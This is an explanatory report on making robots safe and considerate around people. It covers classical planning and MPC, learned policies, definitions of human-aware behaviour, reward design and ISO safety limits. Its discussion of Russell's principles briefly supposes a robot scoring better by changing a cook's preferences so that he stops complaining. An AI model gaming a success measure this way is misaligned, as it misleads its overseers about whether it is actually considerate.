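# Designing robots that behave safely and considerately around people: classical and learning-based approaches

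## Classical robots, learned robots and the people around them

Human–robot interaction is the study of robots that share space, objects or tasks with people. Much of it concerns how to build a robot that does its job without injuring people, frightening them, getting in their way or working against what they are trying to do. Engineers have two broad approaches. In classical robotics, they write explicit models of the robot and its surroundings, along with the goals and limits of its motion, and software computes the motion from these. In robot learning, the robot learns some or all of its behaviour from data or by trial and error.

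For decades the problem rarely arose, because factories kept people and robots apart. Industrial arms worked behind fences, in surroundings engineers had arranged to suit them. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) describes such a production line as "designed to admit no surprises". In 1996 J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented the cobot, or collaborative robot, after General Motors sought robot-like equipment safe enough to work alongside people. The first cobots had no driving power of their own, so the worker supplied the force and the machine steered the load. Later cobots have motors, and their makers rely on light construction, rounded edges, limits on speed and force, or sensors that detect a person nearby to keep people safe.

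Robots have since spread into warehouses, hospitals and shops. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), in its *Press Releases* (2026), counted 5 million industrial robots at work in factories in 2025. That year manufacturers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, 24% more than the year before. Of these, 117,000 were for transport and logistics, where robots often drive along aisles and corridors that people also use on foot.

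### The robot in the kitchen

A wheeled robot with one arm has to cross a kitchen where a man is cooking and hand a mug of tea to a woman at the table. No fence separates the robot from either person.

The obvious failure is a collision, in which the base runs into the cook's heel or the arm hits him as it swings. But the errand can also go wrong without the robot touching anyone. If the robot comes up fast behind the cook, it may startle him into knocking a pan off the stove. If it stops between the counter and the table to compute a new route, it blocks his way to the sink just when he needs to drain the pasta. If the woman reaches for the sugar and the software takes this as a sign that she is ready for the mug, the gripper opens over her wrist. The tea may also be hot enough to scald her, so even a handover at the right place and speed is bad if the mug is full to the brim or the gripper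 covers the handle.

A bumper switch can detect the collision. To avoid the other problems, a robot needs some representation of what the cook can see, where he is heading, what the woman wants, and what is in the mug. Classical and learned robots get this information in different ways.

### Sense, estimate, plan, control

A classical robot divides the errand among separate programs. Cameras, laser scanners and joint sensors provide raw measurements. An estimator combines these over time into a best guess of the state, which includes where the robot, the table and the cook are and how fast the cook is moving. A planner turns the state and the goal into a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point. A controller turns the trajectory into motor commands and corrects deviations from it. New measurements then start the cycle again. Gammelli and colleagues teach much the same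 division under the name See–Think–Act.

In practice the programs run at the same time but at different rates. In Gammelli and colleagues' example of a small drone, object detection runs about 30 times a second, the 3D map updates about twice a second, the planner runs about 10 times a second and the flight controller runs 200 times a second. The kitchen map could therefore be half a second old when the planner uses it. A cook walking at a metre a second would by then be half a metre from where the map shows him, so the robot needs to update people's positions more often than the furniture's.

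Roboticists use the word "policy" for the rule, hand-written or learned, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. In a classical robot, the policy is the whole chain of programs, often centred on an optimisation. The engineer defines a cost, a number that scores each candidate trajectory, and the planner searches for the trajectory with the lowest cost. Time taken and closeness to the cook might both add to the cost. These terms trade off against each other, so if the detour is long enough, the lowest-cost trajectory will brush past the cook. If the robot should never pass that close, however much time it would save, the engineer instead writes a constraint, a condition the robot must never violate, such as a minimum gap between the arm and anyone's head.

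Model predictive control (MPC) applies these pieces in surroundings that keep changing. The planner looks a short time ahead, the robot carries out only the first step of the plan, and then the planner starts afresh from new measurements. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, introduces it as receding-horizon control, since the end of the plan moves forward with the robot. At every step the planner solves a problem of this form:

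$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(x_k,u_k) + c_{\text{end}}(x_H)$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k), \quad g(x_k,u_k)\le 0$$

Here $x_0$ is the current estimate of the state, $u_k$ is the command at step $k$, and $H$ is the number of steps in the horizon. The function $f$ predicts the next state, $c$ is the cost of each step, $c_{\text{end}}$ scores how much of the errand remains at the end of the horizon, and $g$ collects the constraints. If a step lasts a tenth of a second and $H$ is 30, the robot plans three seconds ahead. It makes a new plan at every step, so if the cook turns from the stove, the robot can plan a slower approach a tenth of a second later.

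The robot plans only three seconds ahead and accounts for anything later only through $c_{\text{end}}$, so it may enter a narrow gap where it will meet the cook after five seconds. A deeper difficulty is that the state includes the cook, so $f$ has to contain a human model, which is an assumption or a learned estimate of how people move, choose and react. Even "he stays where he is" is a human model. Because the constraints apply to predicted states, the robot's plan can satisfy all of them and the robot can still hit the cook if he steps back when the model predicted he would stand still.

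In a purely classical approach, the engineer specifies nearly everything, including the prediction method, the cost function, the constraints, the planning horizon and the human model. The engineer uses data mainly to calibrate sensors and tune parameters.

### Three ways to learn a policy

Imitation learning starts from demonstrations. Usually a person steers the robot remotely through the task while software records the sensor readings and the person's commands. Behavioural cloning, the most direct method, then trains a neural network to produce the recorded action when it receives the recorded observation. The engineer chooses the sensors, the form of the actions, the network and the demonstrators, but writes no cost or reward function, so the rest of the robot's behaviour depends on the recordings. If the operators always approached a seated person from the front, the policy will tend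 to do so too, even though nobody stated that rule. If no recording contains a toddler, the policy has no example of how to act around one. Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues (2026) report in *LeRobot* that one popular method, ACT, yields a well-performing policy from as few as 50 real demonstrations. However, ACT learns only a single task and needs retraining whenever the conditions change.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a score. The robot tries actions, receives a reward $r_t$ at each step $t$, and adjusts its policy $\pi$ to maximise the expected total

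$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward is in effect a cost with the sign reversed, and Lee presents optimal control and reinforcement learning as complementary views of one body of mathematics, the first starting from a model and the second from experience. The engineer specifies the reward and the place where the robot practises, and trial and error finds the behaviour. A reward of one point per delivered mug gives the same mark to a gentle handover and to one that makes the woman jump.

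Robots also fail while they practice, and those failures could hurt a person nearby, such as a cook. One way to avoid this is to train in simulation. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a low-level controller that the humanoid maker Figure trained entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. But a simulator that includes people needs a human model as much as a planner does. Robots can also train in the real world. Cadene and colleagues describe a method in which a person steps in at chosen moments and a learned classifier supplies the reward. They report that it reaches near-perfect success on hard manipulation tasks within one to two hours.

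Vision-language-action models (VLAs) extend learning to many tasks at once. Developers start from a vision-language model, a large neural network that has already learned from images and text, and fine-tune it on recordings of robots at work. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes the resulting policy as a probability distribution over the next several actions, given the current observation and, optionally, an instruction in words. The engineer picks the base model and the robot data, and the person in the room states the task, such as "bring her the tea". Training determines how the robot turns that instruction into movement, including which object it treats as the mug, which way it goes and how close it passes to people. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that a robot can recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it. According to *Deployment-Time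 Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), today's VLAs are well short of human-level reliability and have only a small fraction of the behaviours that a general-purpose robot would need.

### Which parts to write and which to learn

Cadene and colleagues, who build an open-source library for robot learning, argue against the classical pipeline. They say that errors in one program compound in the next, simplified equations describe physical contact inaccurately, and every new setting requires more expert work. These faults do more damage in a house than on a factory line. A team working on humanoid robots defends the classical, model-based approach in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026). They acknowledge that much of the field has moved to end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor readings into motor commands,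 but hold that both approaches can solve many of the same tasks. They also suggest that the model-based approach may keep pace with learned systems as AI coding assistants spread. That forecast is reasonable given how much software such assistants now write.

Both sides argue mainly about getting tasks done, but how someone can change the robot's behaviour towards people matters just as much. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) compares the approaches on this point. Classical controllers encode a preference implicitly in gains (the numbers that set how strongly the controller reacts) and rules of thumb, so a significant change means retuning by hand or even rebuilding the control loop. Optimisation-based methods, including MPC, require the engineer to restate the problem. Learned policies have the advantage here because they can take a preference from demonstrations,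 an adjusted reward or an extra input, and can adapt to one person quickly without redesign.

Failures are generally easier to diagnose in a classical pipeline than in a single learned network. Gao and colleagues consider a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The position estimate may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the motion may have come too late, and investigators need evidence from the component concerned to tell which. A classical pipeline produces this evidence routinely, because each program passes a readable result to the next. A single network that turns camera images into motor commands has no readable intermediate results unless its designers add them.

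Many designs therefore mix the two, so "classical" and "learned" describe parts of a robot better than whole robots. *VIGOR-MPC* (2026) sorts vision-based robots by how much classical structure they keep between perception and control. At one end, a single network does everything. Further along, a learned perception module passes waypoints to a classical controller. Other teams keep the MPC loop and learn only the prediction $f$, one of the approaches that *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) reviews. The humanoid team that defends hand-built models also uses a learned policy for walking through doors.

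### What robots do around people in late 2026

Most robots still repeat narrow tasks, either from a program or under remote control, as Parada (2026) notes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Google DeepMind's announcement of its latest robot models. But robots similar to the one in the kitchen are on the market or close to it. Robot.com, formerly the delivery-robot company Kiwibot, has launched a wheeled humanoid for kitchens and warehouses that packs orders and loads boxes using a learned model, according to Popa (2026) in *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids*. 1X sells a home humanoid, NEO, whose hands have touch sensing and force control, as Vargas (2026) describes in *Home robots can already walk*. NEO costs about $20,000, and the Russian magazine Компьютерра reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним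 неловким нюансом* (2026) that a human operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, so some of the consideration it shows its owner comes from the operator.

In September 2026, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robots had never entered, where they worked autonomously to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots completed 56% of trials, against 9% for a model that had not first trained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour, as Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the raw count as 237 successes in 420 trials in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Figure gave no partial credit and counted a trial as failed if a person had to step in for safety even once, according to 华尔街见闻 in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The robots had practised the three chores elsewhere, so only the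 homes and the objects were new. Apart from the rule on interventions, the pass criteria concern toys, pillows and towels, so a robot could pass while being a nuisance to anyone at home.

Fine handling remains uneven. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Google DeepMind's system unscrews a light bulb in 92% of attempts but ties a bin bag in only 44% and seals a ziplock bag in 40%. The safety evidence is narrower still, because Google DeepMind (2026) evaluated the version of the model that runs on the robot's own computer mainly on standing, two-armed tasks. It places the risks of mobile platforms, which the mug errand requires, outside the model's current scope, and advises developers to add further layers of safety around the model.

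Someone or something has to determine how close that platform may pass behind the cook. An engineer can write the distance into an objective function, or a safety standard can set a minimum. The robot can also learn the distance from recorded demonstrations, which reflect the habits of whoever operated it, or the cook can tell it to "go round the other side". The same choice arises when the robot predicts his next step, sets its speed, or offers or refuses to offer the mug. At each step of the design, who or what determines how the robot should treat the people around it (the engineer, the standard, the data or the person present), and how can anyone check that it does so?

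## Deciding what counts as human-aware behaviour

Roboticists call a robot's behaviour human-aware, in the broadest sense, if it changes because people are present, to protect their safety, comfort and goals. Swinging an arm clear of a cook counts, and so does waiting for him to drain the pasta before crossing behind him. Researchers have proposed narrower definitions, which differ on whether consideration means avoiding harm, having good manners or doing what the people present want.

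### Being safe and feeling safe

*A Survey of Methods for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Lasota, Fong and Shah, 2017) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The survey divides harm into two kinds. Physical safety means preventing unintended or unwanted contact and, where a task needs contact, keeping the forces below the thresholds for discomfort or injury. Psychological safety means preventing the indirect harm that comes from stress, discomfort or breaches of social convention. For example, working near a factory robot that uses a sharp cutting tool can be stressful, even if the robot stops whenever anyone comes too close and so cuts nobody. The survey counts this as harm because stress can damage health.

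Perceived safety means how safe people feel near a robot. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021), a survey, lists psychological safety, trust, comfort, stress, fear and anxiety as terms for related concepts. Perceived safety can differ from actual safety in both directions. *Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (Kruse, Pandey and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which people felt unsafe when a robot drove towards them, in one example at 4.5 metres a second, even though it stopped safely half a metre away. It also points out that motion can feel safe to an observer and still end in a collision. This second mismatch is more dangerous in a kitchen, because a cook who feels safe has no reason to keep clear of the robot's arm.

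In *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, a lecture at the Swedish university KTH, Linard adds normative safety, which means following standards and best practice to reduce risk, for example by fitting the robot with an extra sensor. To find out whether the sensor helped, engineers have to count accidents with and without it, which measures objective safety, and ask people how safe they feel. A robot can therefore meet every relevant standard and still frighten its owner. Lasota and colleagues also warn that the standards at the time covered industrial robots and were too narrow for uses such as helping elderly people.

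### Manners and other people's goals

Kruse and colleagues sort research on robot navigation by three aims. Comfort is "the absence of annoyance and stress", naturalness is similarity to people in low-level movement patterns, and sociability is keeping to explicit cultural conventions, such as which side of a corridor to use. Researchers who aim for comfort look for whatever bothers people and remove it, which gives them little guidance once nothing is obviously wrong. Those who aim for naturalness have a measurable target, the difference between the robot's path or speed and a person's.

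These aims can conflict. In corridor experiments that Kruse and colleagues review, people generally felt better when the robot passed them at a greater distance, but a few times they found a large distance unnatural.

Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, wanted a definition that the whole field could use. Their socially navigating robot reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that the experience of those around it "is not degraded or is even enhanced". They break this down into eight principles:

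- **Safety:** protect people, other robots and the surroundings.
- **Comfort:** avoid causing annoyance or stress.
- **Legibility:** move so that others can infer the robot's goal.
- **Politeness:** be considerate, for instance by not cutting people off or by saying "excuse me".
- **Social competency:** follow local norms for sharing space.
- **Understanding other agents:** predict and accommodate what others are doing.
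- **Proactivity:** take the initiative to prevent or resolve a conflict.
- **Contextual appropriateness:** adjust the balance among the other principles to the situation.

Proactivity is the biggest difference between this list and a definition based on harm. A robot that stops whenever someone approaches is physically safe, but if the cook also stops to let it pass, neither can proceed. Francis and colleagues compare this to a four-way junction where every driver waits for the others. One driver has to go first or wave another through.

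They treat the first seven principles as objectives for the robot to optimise alongside its task, and context as the thing that sets their weights. Written as a cost, this is

$$C = C_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i=1}^{7} w_i(\text{context})\,C_i,$$

where $C_i$ is the penalty for falling short of principle $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight in the current context. Context includes the local culture, the abilities and history of the people present, the space, the task, and whether people are alone or in a group. A robot may need to drive more slowly in a day-care centre than in an office with the same floor plan.

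The formula puts safety in the same sum as politeness, so taken literally, it would let the robot accept a higher risk of injury in return for a large enough gain elsewhere. Francis and colleagues also call not harming others a minimal requirement, which suggests treating safety as a constraint. An engineer who adopts their principles should probably take physical injury out of the sum and set a separate limit on it.

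### Preferences the robot does not know

All these definitions assume that experts can describe good behaviour in advance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that they rarely can. In the usual approach, which he calls the standard model, people specify an objective and the machine pursues it. Planners that minimise a cost and learners that maximise a reward both follow this model. If the objective leaves something out, a more capable machine will pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

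Russell's alternative, from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), has three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

*You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the principles as a guide for developers rather than laws to hard-code. They also differ from Asimov's laws in content. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says that Asimov's third law, which tells a robot to preserve itself, is unnecessary.

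Under Russell's principles, the robot with the mug tries to learn what this woman wants instead of following a fixed description of a good handover. If she draws back her hand, the robot treats that as evidence about her preferences, since she may not want tea at all. Russell formalises this idea as assistance games, in which a robot works for a person whose goals it has to infer. But the principles alone give an engineer little guidance for the first handover, before the robot has any evidence about her. The robot needs some prior knowledge or fixed limits from the start, because nobody should have to be scalded for it to learn.

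Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, take a wider view. Human factors is the established field that designs equipment around people's abilities and limitations. Humanoid factors, as they define it, is the design of humanoids and their surroundings so that the robots can adapt to human settings and keep working there "safely, efficiently, and intelligibly". The framework has four pillars:

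- **Physical:** do the robot's body, sensors and power supply suit the place and the task?
- **Cognitive:** does it reason and act in ways people can follow, even when it is uncertain?
- **Social:** does it coordinate with people's expectations and norms?
- **Ethical:** is its behaviour acceptable, and is someone accountable for it?

The framework covers matters that motion-based definitions leave out. A kitchen robot might give the cook plenty of room while storing video of his family without their consent, which would be a fault only under the ethical pillar. Liu and colleagues say that one failure often involves several pillars.

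Liu and colleagues also want humanoids to be "human compatible" and reject human-likeness as a goal, since a robot that imitates people can deceive or unsettle them, or lead them to trust it too much. This conflicts with treating naturalness as an end in itself. They still value resemblance where it helps people understand the robot. They recommend human-like ranges of joint motion, because people find such movements easier to predict, and they compare a humanoid's pointing movements with a law of human timing.

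### What role does the person play?

The cook has a different role in each definition. For physical safety, he is a hazard, and the robot must avoid contact with him. Francis and colleagues treat him as a partner with his own goals, with whom the robot must coordinate. For naturalness, he is a source of data, because researchers record how people move and reproduce it. For Russell, he holds the objective, and his behaviour is evidence of what it is. Liu and colleagues mostly describe people as partners who adapt to the robot while it adapts to them, but also insist that people must always be able to shut it down.

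One errand can involve several roles. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset of 164 hours of robot demonstrations, all recorded with a person in the workspace, distinguishes collaborators, coworkers and supervisors. The cook is a coworker because he and the robot have separate tasks in a shared space. The woman becomes a collaborator when she takes the mug and a supervisor if she waves the robot away.

Particular systems don't fit a neat division in which classical robotics treats people as hazards or partners and robot learning treats them as sources of data or holders of the objective. The division does have some historical support. *Think When It Matters* (2026) recounts that early frameworks for social navigation relied on fixed geometric rules and that reinforcement learning has since become a standard approach.

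*Viewing Robot Navigation in Human Environment as a Cooperative Activity* (Khambhaita and Alami, 2017) presents a classical planner that computes the robot's path and a suggested path for the person in a single optimisation. In a corridor, the robot moves to its right well before it has to, which offers the person a way past. The engineer can adjust the weights so that the robot makes most of the effort. The planner treats the person as a partner, but it also uses people as a source of data, since its limits on human speed and acceleration come from measurements of pedestrians. If the person chooses the other side, the robot changes its path, so the person also has some say over the outcome.

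Learned policies can treat people as little more than obstacles. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, complain that several existing methods, some classical and some learned, handle people "merely as moving geometric shapes". Their policy, JESSI, estimates people's positions and speeds from laser scans. During training, however, the simulated people could not see the robot. The researchers chose this so that avoiding collisions with them would depend entirely on the policy, but it also meant nobody made way for the robot, so it had no chance to learn cooperation. The researchers also hand-coded the reward for keeping a distance.

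Some learned systems can look considerate without understanding what people are doing. *FLUX* (2026) credits its navigation policy with "superior social awareness" because the policy makes a more decisive detour around a person, but lists the lack of explicit social reasoning among its limitations. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) calls robots human-aware if they have models of human cognition and social behaviour. This definition would exclude a policy without such models, but a robot could meet it and still use its models poorly.

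Learned policies did not always keep more distance from people than classical planners. In one set of Van Der Meer and colleagues' simulations, a classical planner that penalised collision risk stayed more than half a metre from everyone for 93.5% of its path, against 90.1% for the main version of JESSI, a learned policy. JESSI's advantage was in finishing the trip, as it ran out of time in only 4.0% of trials, compared with 18.5% for the classical planner.

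The person's role therefore depends mostly on the objective and training conditions that engineers choose. The division does hold in one respect. If a person is to hold the objective in Russell's sense, the robot has to infer what they want while it works, which requires some form of learning even if a classical planner then computes the motion.

### One requirement in four forms

Whichever definition engineers adopt, they have to turn it into something a robot can use. Suppose the requirement is that the robot should hand over the mug without alarming the woman. An engineer could write it in any of these forms:

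| Form | The handover requirement |
|---|---|
| Constraint | Within two metres of her, the gripper's speed towards her in metres per second never exceeds half its distance from her in metres. |
| Cost term | Each candidate trajectory incurs a penalty that grows with the gripper's speed towards her divided by its distance from her. |
| Learned preference | She and other people compare pairs of handovers, software fits a reward to their choices, and the robot picks the handover with the highest reward. |
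| Rule in words | "Bring it slowly, from where she can see you, and don't let go until she has hold of it." |

The constraint adapts a speed limit that Kruse and colleagues report from the experiment with the fast robot. It is $v \le kr$, where $v$ is the gripper's speed towards her, $r$ is its distance from her and $k$ is 0.5 per second here. The gripper may move at up to 50 centimetres a second when it is one metre away, but only 10 centimetres a second when it is 20 centimetres away. At the limit, it takes about six seconds to go from one metre away to five centimetres away. It never quite reaches her, so she has to take the mug from it.

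The constraint guarantees that the robot will not exceed the speed limit as it approaches a person, provided it measures the distance correctly and its motors respond as commanded. The person can still lean quickly into the gripper, and the robot can stay within the limit while slowly bringing a mug over their shoulder from behind. Strict requirements can also leave the robot with no acceptable plan. Van Der Meer and colleagues found that when a risk-averse classical planner's uncertainty about people's future positions grew too large, every trajectory it considered had a high probability of collision, and it failed to reach its goal.

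Cost terms make it easier to find a compromise, and the engineer can add more of them. The hospital planner in *Enhancing robot reliability for health-care facilities by means of Human-Aware Navigation Planning* (2024) has one cost for coming too close to people and another for appearing suddenly from behind, which would deal with the mug over the shoulder. But even a perfect optimiser guarantees only the lowest total cost, so any single term can still be high.

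The reward for JESSI shows how much the numbers matter. Reaching the goal earns 1 point. For every quarter-second step that the robot spends within 20 centimetres of someone, it loses

$$\frac{(0.2-d)\times 0.25}{2}$$

points, where $d$ is the distance in metres. At 10 centimetres that is 0.0125 points a step. Leaving aside discounting and the smaller reward terms, the robot could travel 10 centimetres from a person for 20 seconds before the penalty cancelled the reward for arriving. At 21 centimetres it would pay no penalty at all. A collision with a person costs 0.5 points, half of what arriving is worth.

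A reward learned from people's choices can capture preferences that nobody thought to specify. In one study that Kruse and colleagues review, seated people preferred a robot to hand them an object from the front rather than diagonally, and a reward fitted to such choices could pick this up without a separate term. Engineers can measure how often the fitted reward agrees with people's choices on new comparisons, but this gives a statistical guarantee that holds only for similar people and handovers. People also judge by what they can see, so they may choose a handover that looks graceful even though the robot's grip is about to slip.

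A robot can enforce a requirement strictly or loosely, whatever the requirement's source. Linard describes putting perceived safety in reinforcement learning either in the reward, where the robot can trade it off against other goals, or in a shield, which blocks unacceptable actions. One project on Linard's reading list built such a shield from human feedback, so a learned preference can also work as a constraint.

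The rule in words is the only form that the woman could read, dispute or extend. It can also refer to what things are, for example by adding that the robot must never hand a hot drink to a child, which is a matter of semantic safety. But the wording alone does not guarantee how the robot will move. Another component has to decide how fast "slowly" is and whether she "has hold of it", and it can be wrong.

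Most practical designs mix these forms. *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (2025) defines the navigation problem, in slightly simplified form, as

$$\min_{\tau}\; c(\tau)+\lambda\,c^{s}(\tau,\tau_{1:N}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad A(\tau)\cap A_i(\tau_i)=\emptyset \ \text{ for every person } i.$$

Here $\tau$ is the robot's trajectory, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_N$ are the trajectories of the $N$ people, $c$ is the cost of getting to the goal, $c^s$ is the social cost and $A$ is the space that a body occupies along its trajectory. The constraint forbids overlap with people, and the original formulation also forbids overlap with fixed obstacles. The social cost $c^s$ covers all other consideration for people, and $\lambda$ sets how much efficiency the robot will give up for it. If $\lambda$ is zero, the formulation allows the robot to pass a millimetre from the cook.

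### Objections to these definitions

One complaint is that "social" covers too many things to be useful. Francis and colleagues concede that it could be a "suitcase word", Marvin Minsky's term for a word that carries several concepts inside it. Published criteria vary widely. In *SocialNav-Map* (2025), a robot succeeds at social navigation if it reaches its goal and typically stays at least 10 centimetres from people. *Human-centered AI with focus on Human-robot interaction* (Mortezapour and Vitiello, 2025) lists the needs that human-centred robots should meet, from basic effectiveness to helping achieve the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals.

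Francis and colleagues recommend that researchers state which principles they are studying and in what context. They do not propose a single test, because research groups have different aims. Stating the principles and context helps readers compare papers, but Chhetri, Torrejón and colleagues (2025) report in *A short methodological review on social robot navigation benchmarking* that the field still has no agreement on how to benchmark social navigation.

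Another objection is that norms vary with culture and from person to person. Many planners use distances from the anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who found that people keep 45 to 120 centimetres from friends and 1.2 to 3.6 metres from acquaintances and strangers. Kruse and colleagues note that Hall's model describes people standing and interacting with each other, and that it is an open question how to adapt it for robots. In a small kitchen, the robot may be unable to keep 1.2 metres away from anyone. Linard adds that age, cultural background, previous experience and a general tendency to trust all affect how safe people feel.

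*Learning social navigation from demonstrations with conditional neural processes* argues that, because of this variety, engineers cannot realistically hand-craft behaviour for every society and type of environment, so robots should learn from observations. The argument is strong where the differences are too subtle to list, but weaker where they are simple. An installer can switch a classical robot from the right side of a corridor to the left by changing one setting, while a policy trained in one country may need new data to make the same change. With either approach, the robot won't know what this particular cook likes unless it can learn from him or he can tell it.

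Russell's principles are meant for that case, but he acknowledges that preferences change and that a machine might gain by changing them. For example, a cook who has learned to press himself against the counter whenever the robot passes may stop complaining. If fewer complaints count as success, the robot would then score better without becoming more considerate.

Principles also conflict. Francis and colleagues give the example of a crash-cart robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor in a hospital, where politeness matters less than arriving in time. They answer that context changes the weight given to each principle. This is sensible but leaves much unresolved, because the robot has to recognise the emergency, which they admit is difficult, and someone has to choose the new weights.

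Some conflicts are harder to settle by weighting. The HRI Value Compass page *Welfare* describes proposals for care robots that would turn off appliances or restrain a person's movement to prevent an accident. A kitchen robot that switches off a burner might prevent a fire or ruin the cook's dinner, and the cook may reasonably think the decision is his. Two people can want incompatible things, as when the cook needs a clear path to the sink just as someone else wants her tea. One of the open problems Russell lists for his approach is how a machine should weigh several people's interests.

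Even in the emergency, context should not change everything about how the robot behaves. The crash-cart robot may cut in front of a visitor without saying "excuse me", but it may not knock her down. Liu and colleagues likewise call for "non-negotiable boundaries" against physical harm, enforced with limits on force, torque and collision energy. They also want a robot's guardrails to adapt to different users and surroundings. Both demands are reasonable only if the robot cannot relax its own limits on injury, so engineers have to fix those limits before they let context or learning adjust the rest.

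## Setting limits on distance, speed and contact force

To protect people from injury, safety standards for factory robots already set limits on distance, speed and force that an inspector can measure. The central standard is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, who combine a robot with a gripper and a workplace to do a particular job.

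*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition did not address robots and people working together, so in 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on force, pressure and speed. The 2025 edition incorporated that content after nearly eight years of work, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

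The new edition also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that people who believe a cobot is safe by design may take too few precautions. Under the revised standard, engineers can design and validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot on its own. A light, rounded arm that may be harmless when holding a sponge could be dangerous when holding a boning knife.

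### From hazards to safety functions

Engineers start with a risk assessment, in which they list the ways the robot could hurt someone, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse, and estimate how severe and how likely each injury is. They then try to remove the hazards by changing the design, add protective devices against those that remain, and warn users about any risk still left. If the kitchen robot's arm could trap the cook's hand against the counter, a weaker motor would be a design change and a sensor that stops the arm would be a protective device. A warning in the manual is the weakest measure because it doesn't protect a cook who hasn't read it.

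Protective devices can fail too. A protective function is safety-rated if its maker has shown that it meets a level of reliability set by a safety standard. The standard ISO 13849-1, for example, uses performance levels from a (lowest) to e (highest), based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. Level d requires a probability below one in a million. If one person approached every hour and a camera program missed one in 1,000 of them, it would fail about a thousand times as often as level d allows.

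The 2011 edition generally required level d for safety-related control functions. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the 2025 edition suggests a default level for each function, which a designer can depart from after a more thorough risk assessment. The default is d for a protective stop, which a device such as a laser scanner can trigger, and for the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres a second. It is only c for the emergency stop, probably because this is a backup that depends on someone pressing a button. Very weak robots form a new Class 1, for which level b is usually enough.

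Safety functions usually run separately from the software that plans the robot's motion. A safety controller can limit an arm's speed regardless of why the arm is moving, so it works with a learned policy as well as a classical planner. Safety filters, which check a policy's proposed actions, rely on the same separation.

### Keeping far enough away to stop

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists the four modes of collaborative operation set out in ISO/TS 15066: a monitored stop, hand guiding, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. The last two use formulas that relate the robot's speed to distance or contact force.

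Under speed and separation monitoring, the robot may move near a person only while it is far enough away to stop before they touch. Suppose the cook turns and walks straight towards the arm at speed $v_h$. The robot needs a reaction time $T_r$ to detect him and start braking, and during that time it keeps moving at speed $v_r$. It then brakes for a time $T_s$ and covers a stopping distance $S_s$. The cook keeps walking throughout. Adding up these movements and the margins for error gives the protective distance:

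$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_rT_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

*Safe physical HRI* (2019) defines the margins. $C$ is how far part of a body can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot. If the robot does not measure the person's speed, $v_h$ is 1.6 metres a second, as *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes. Take a robot that moves at 1.0 metre a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3:

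| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The cook walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| The robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| The robot brakes | stopping distance | 0.15 m |
| Margins | $C + Z_d + Z_r$ | 0.20 m |
| **Protective distance** | | **1.09 m** |

More than half of this distance comes from the cook's own walking. A slower reaction increases the distance, because both he and the robot keep moving until the robot brakes. If the robot took 0.5 seconds to react because its map was that far out of date, the protective distance would rise to 2.13 metres. In a small kitchen, the robot could then rarely move at full speed.

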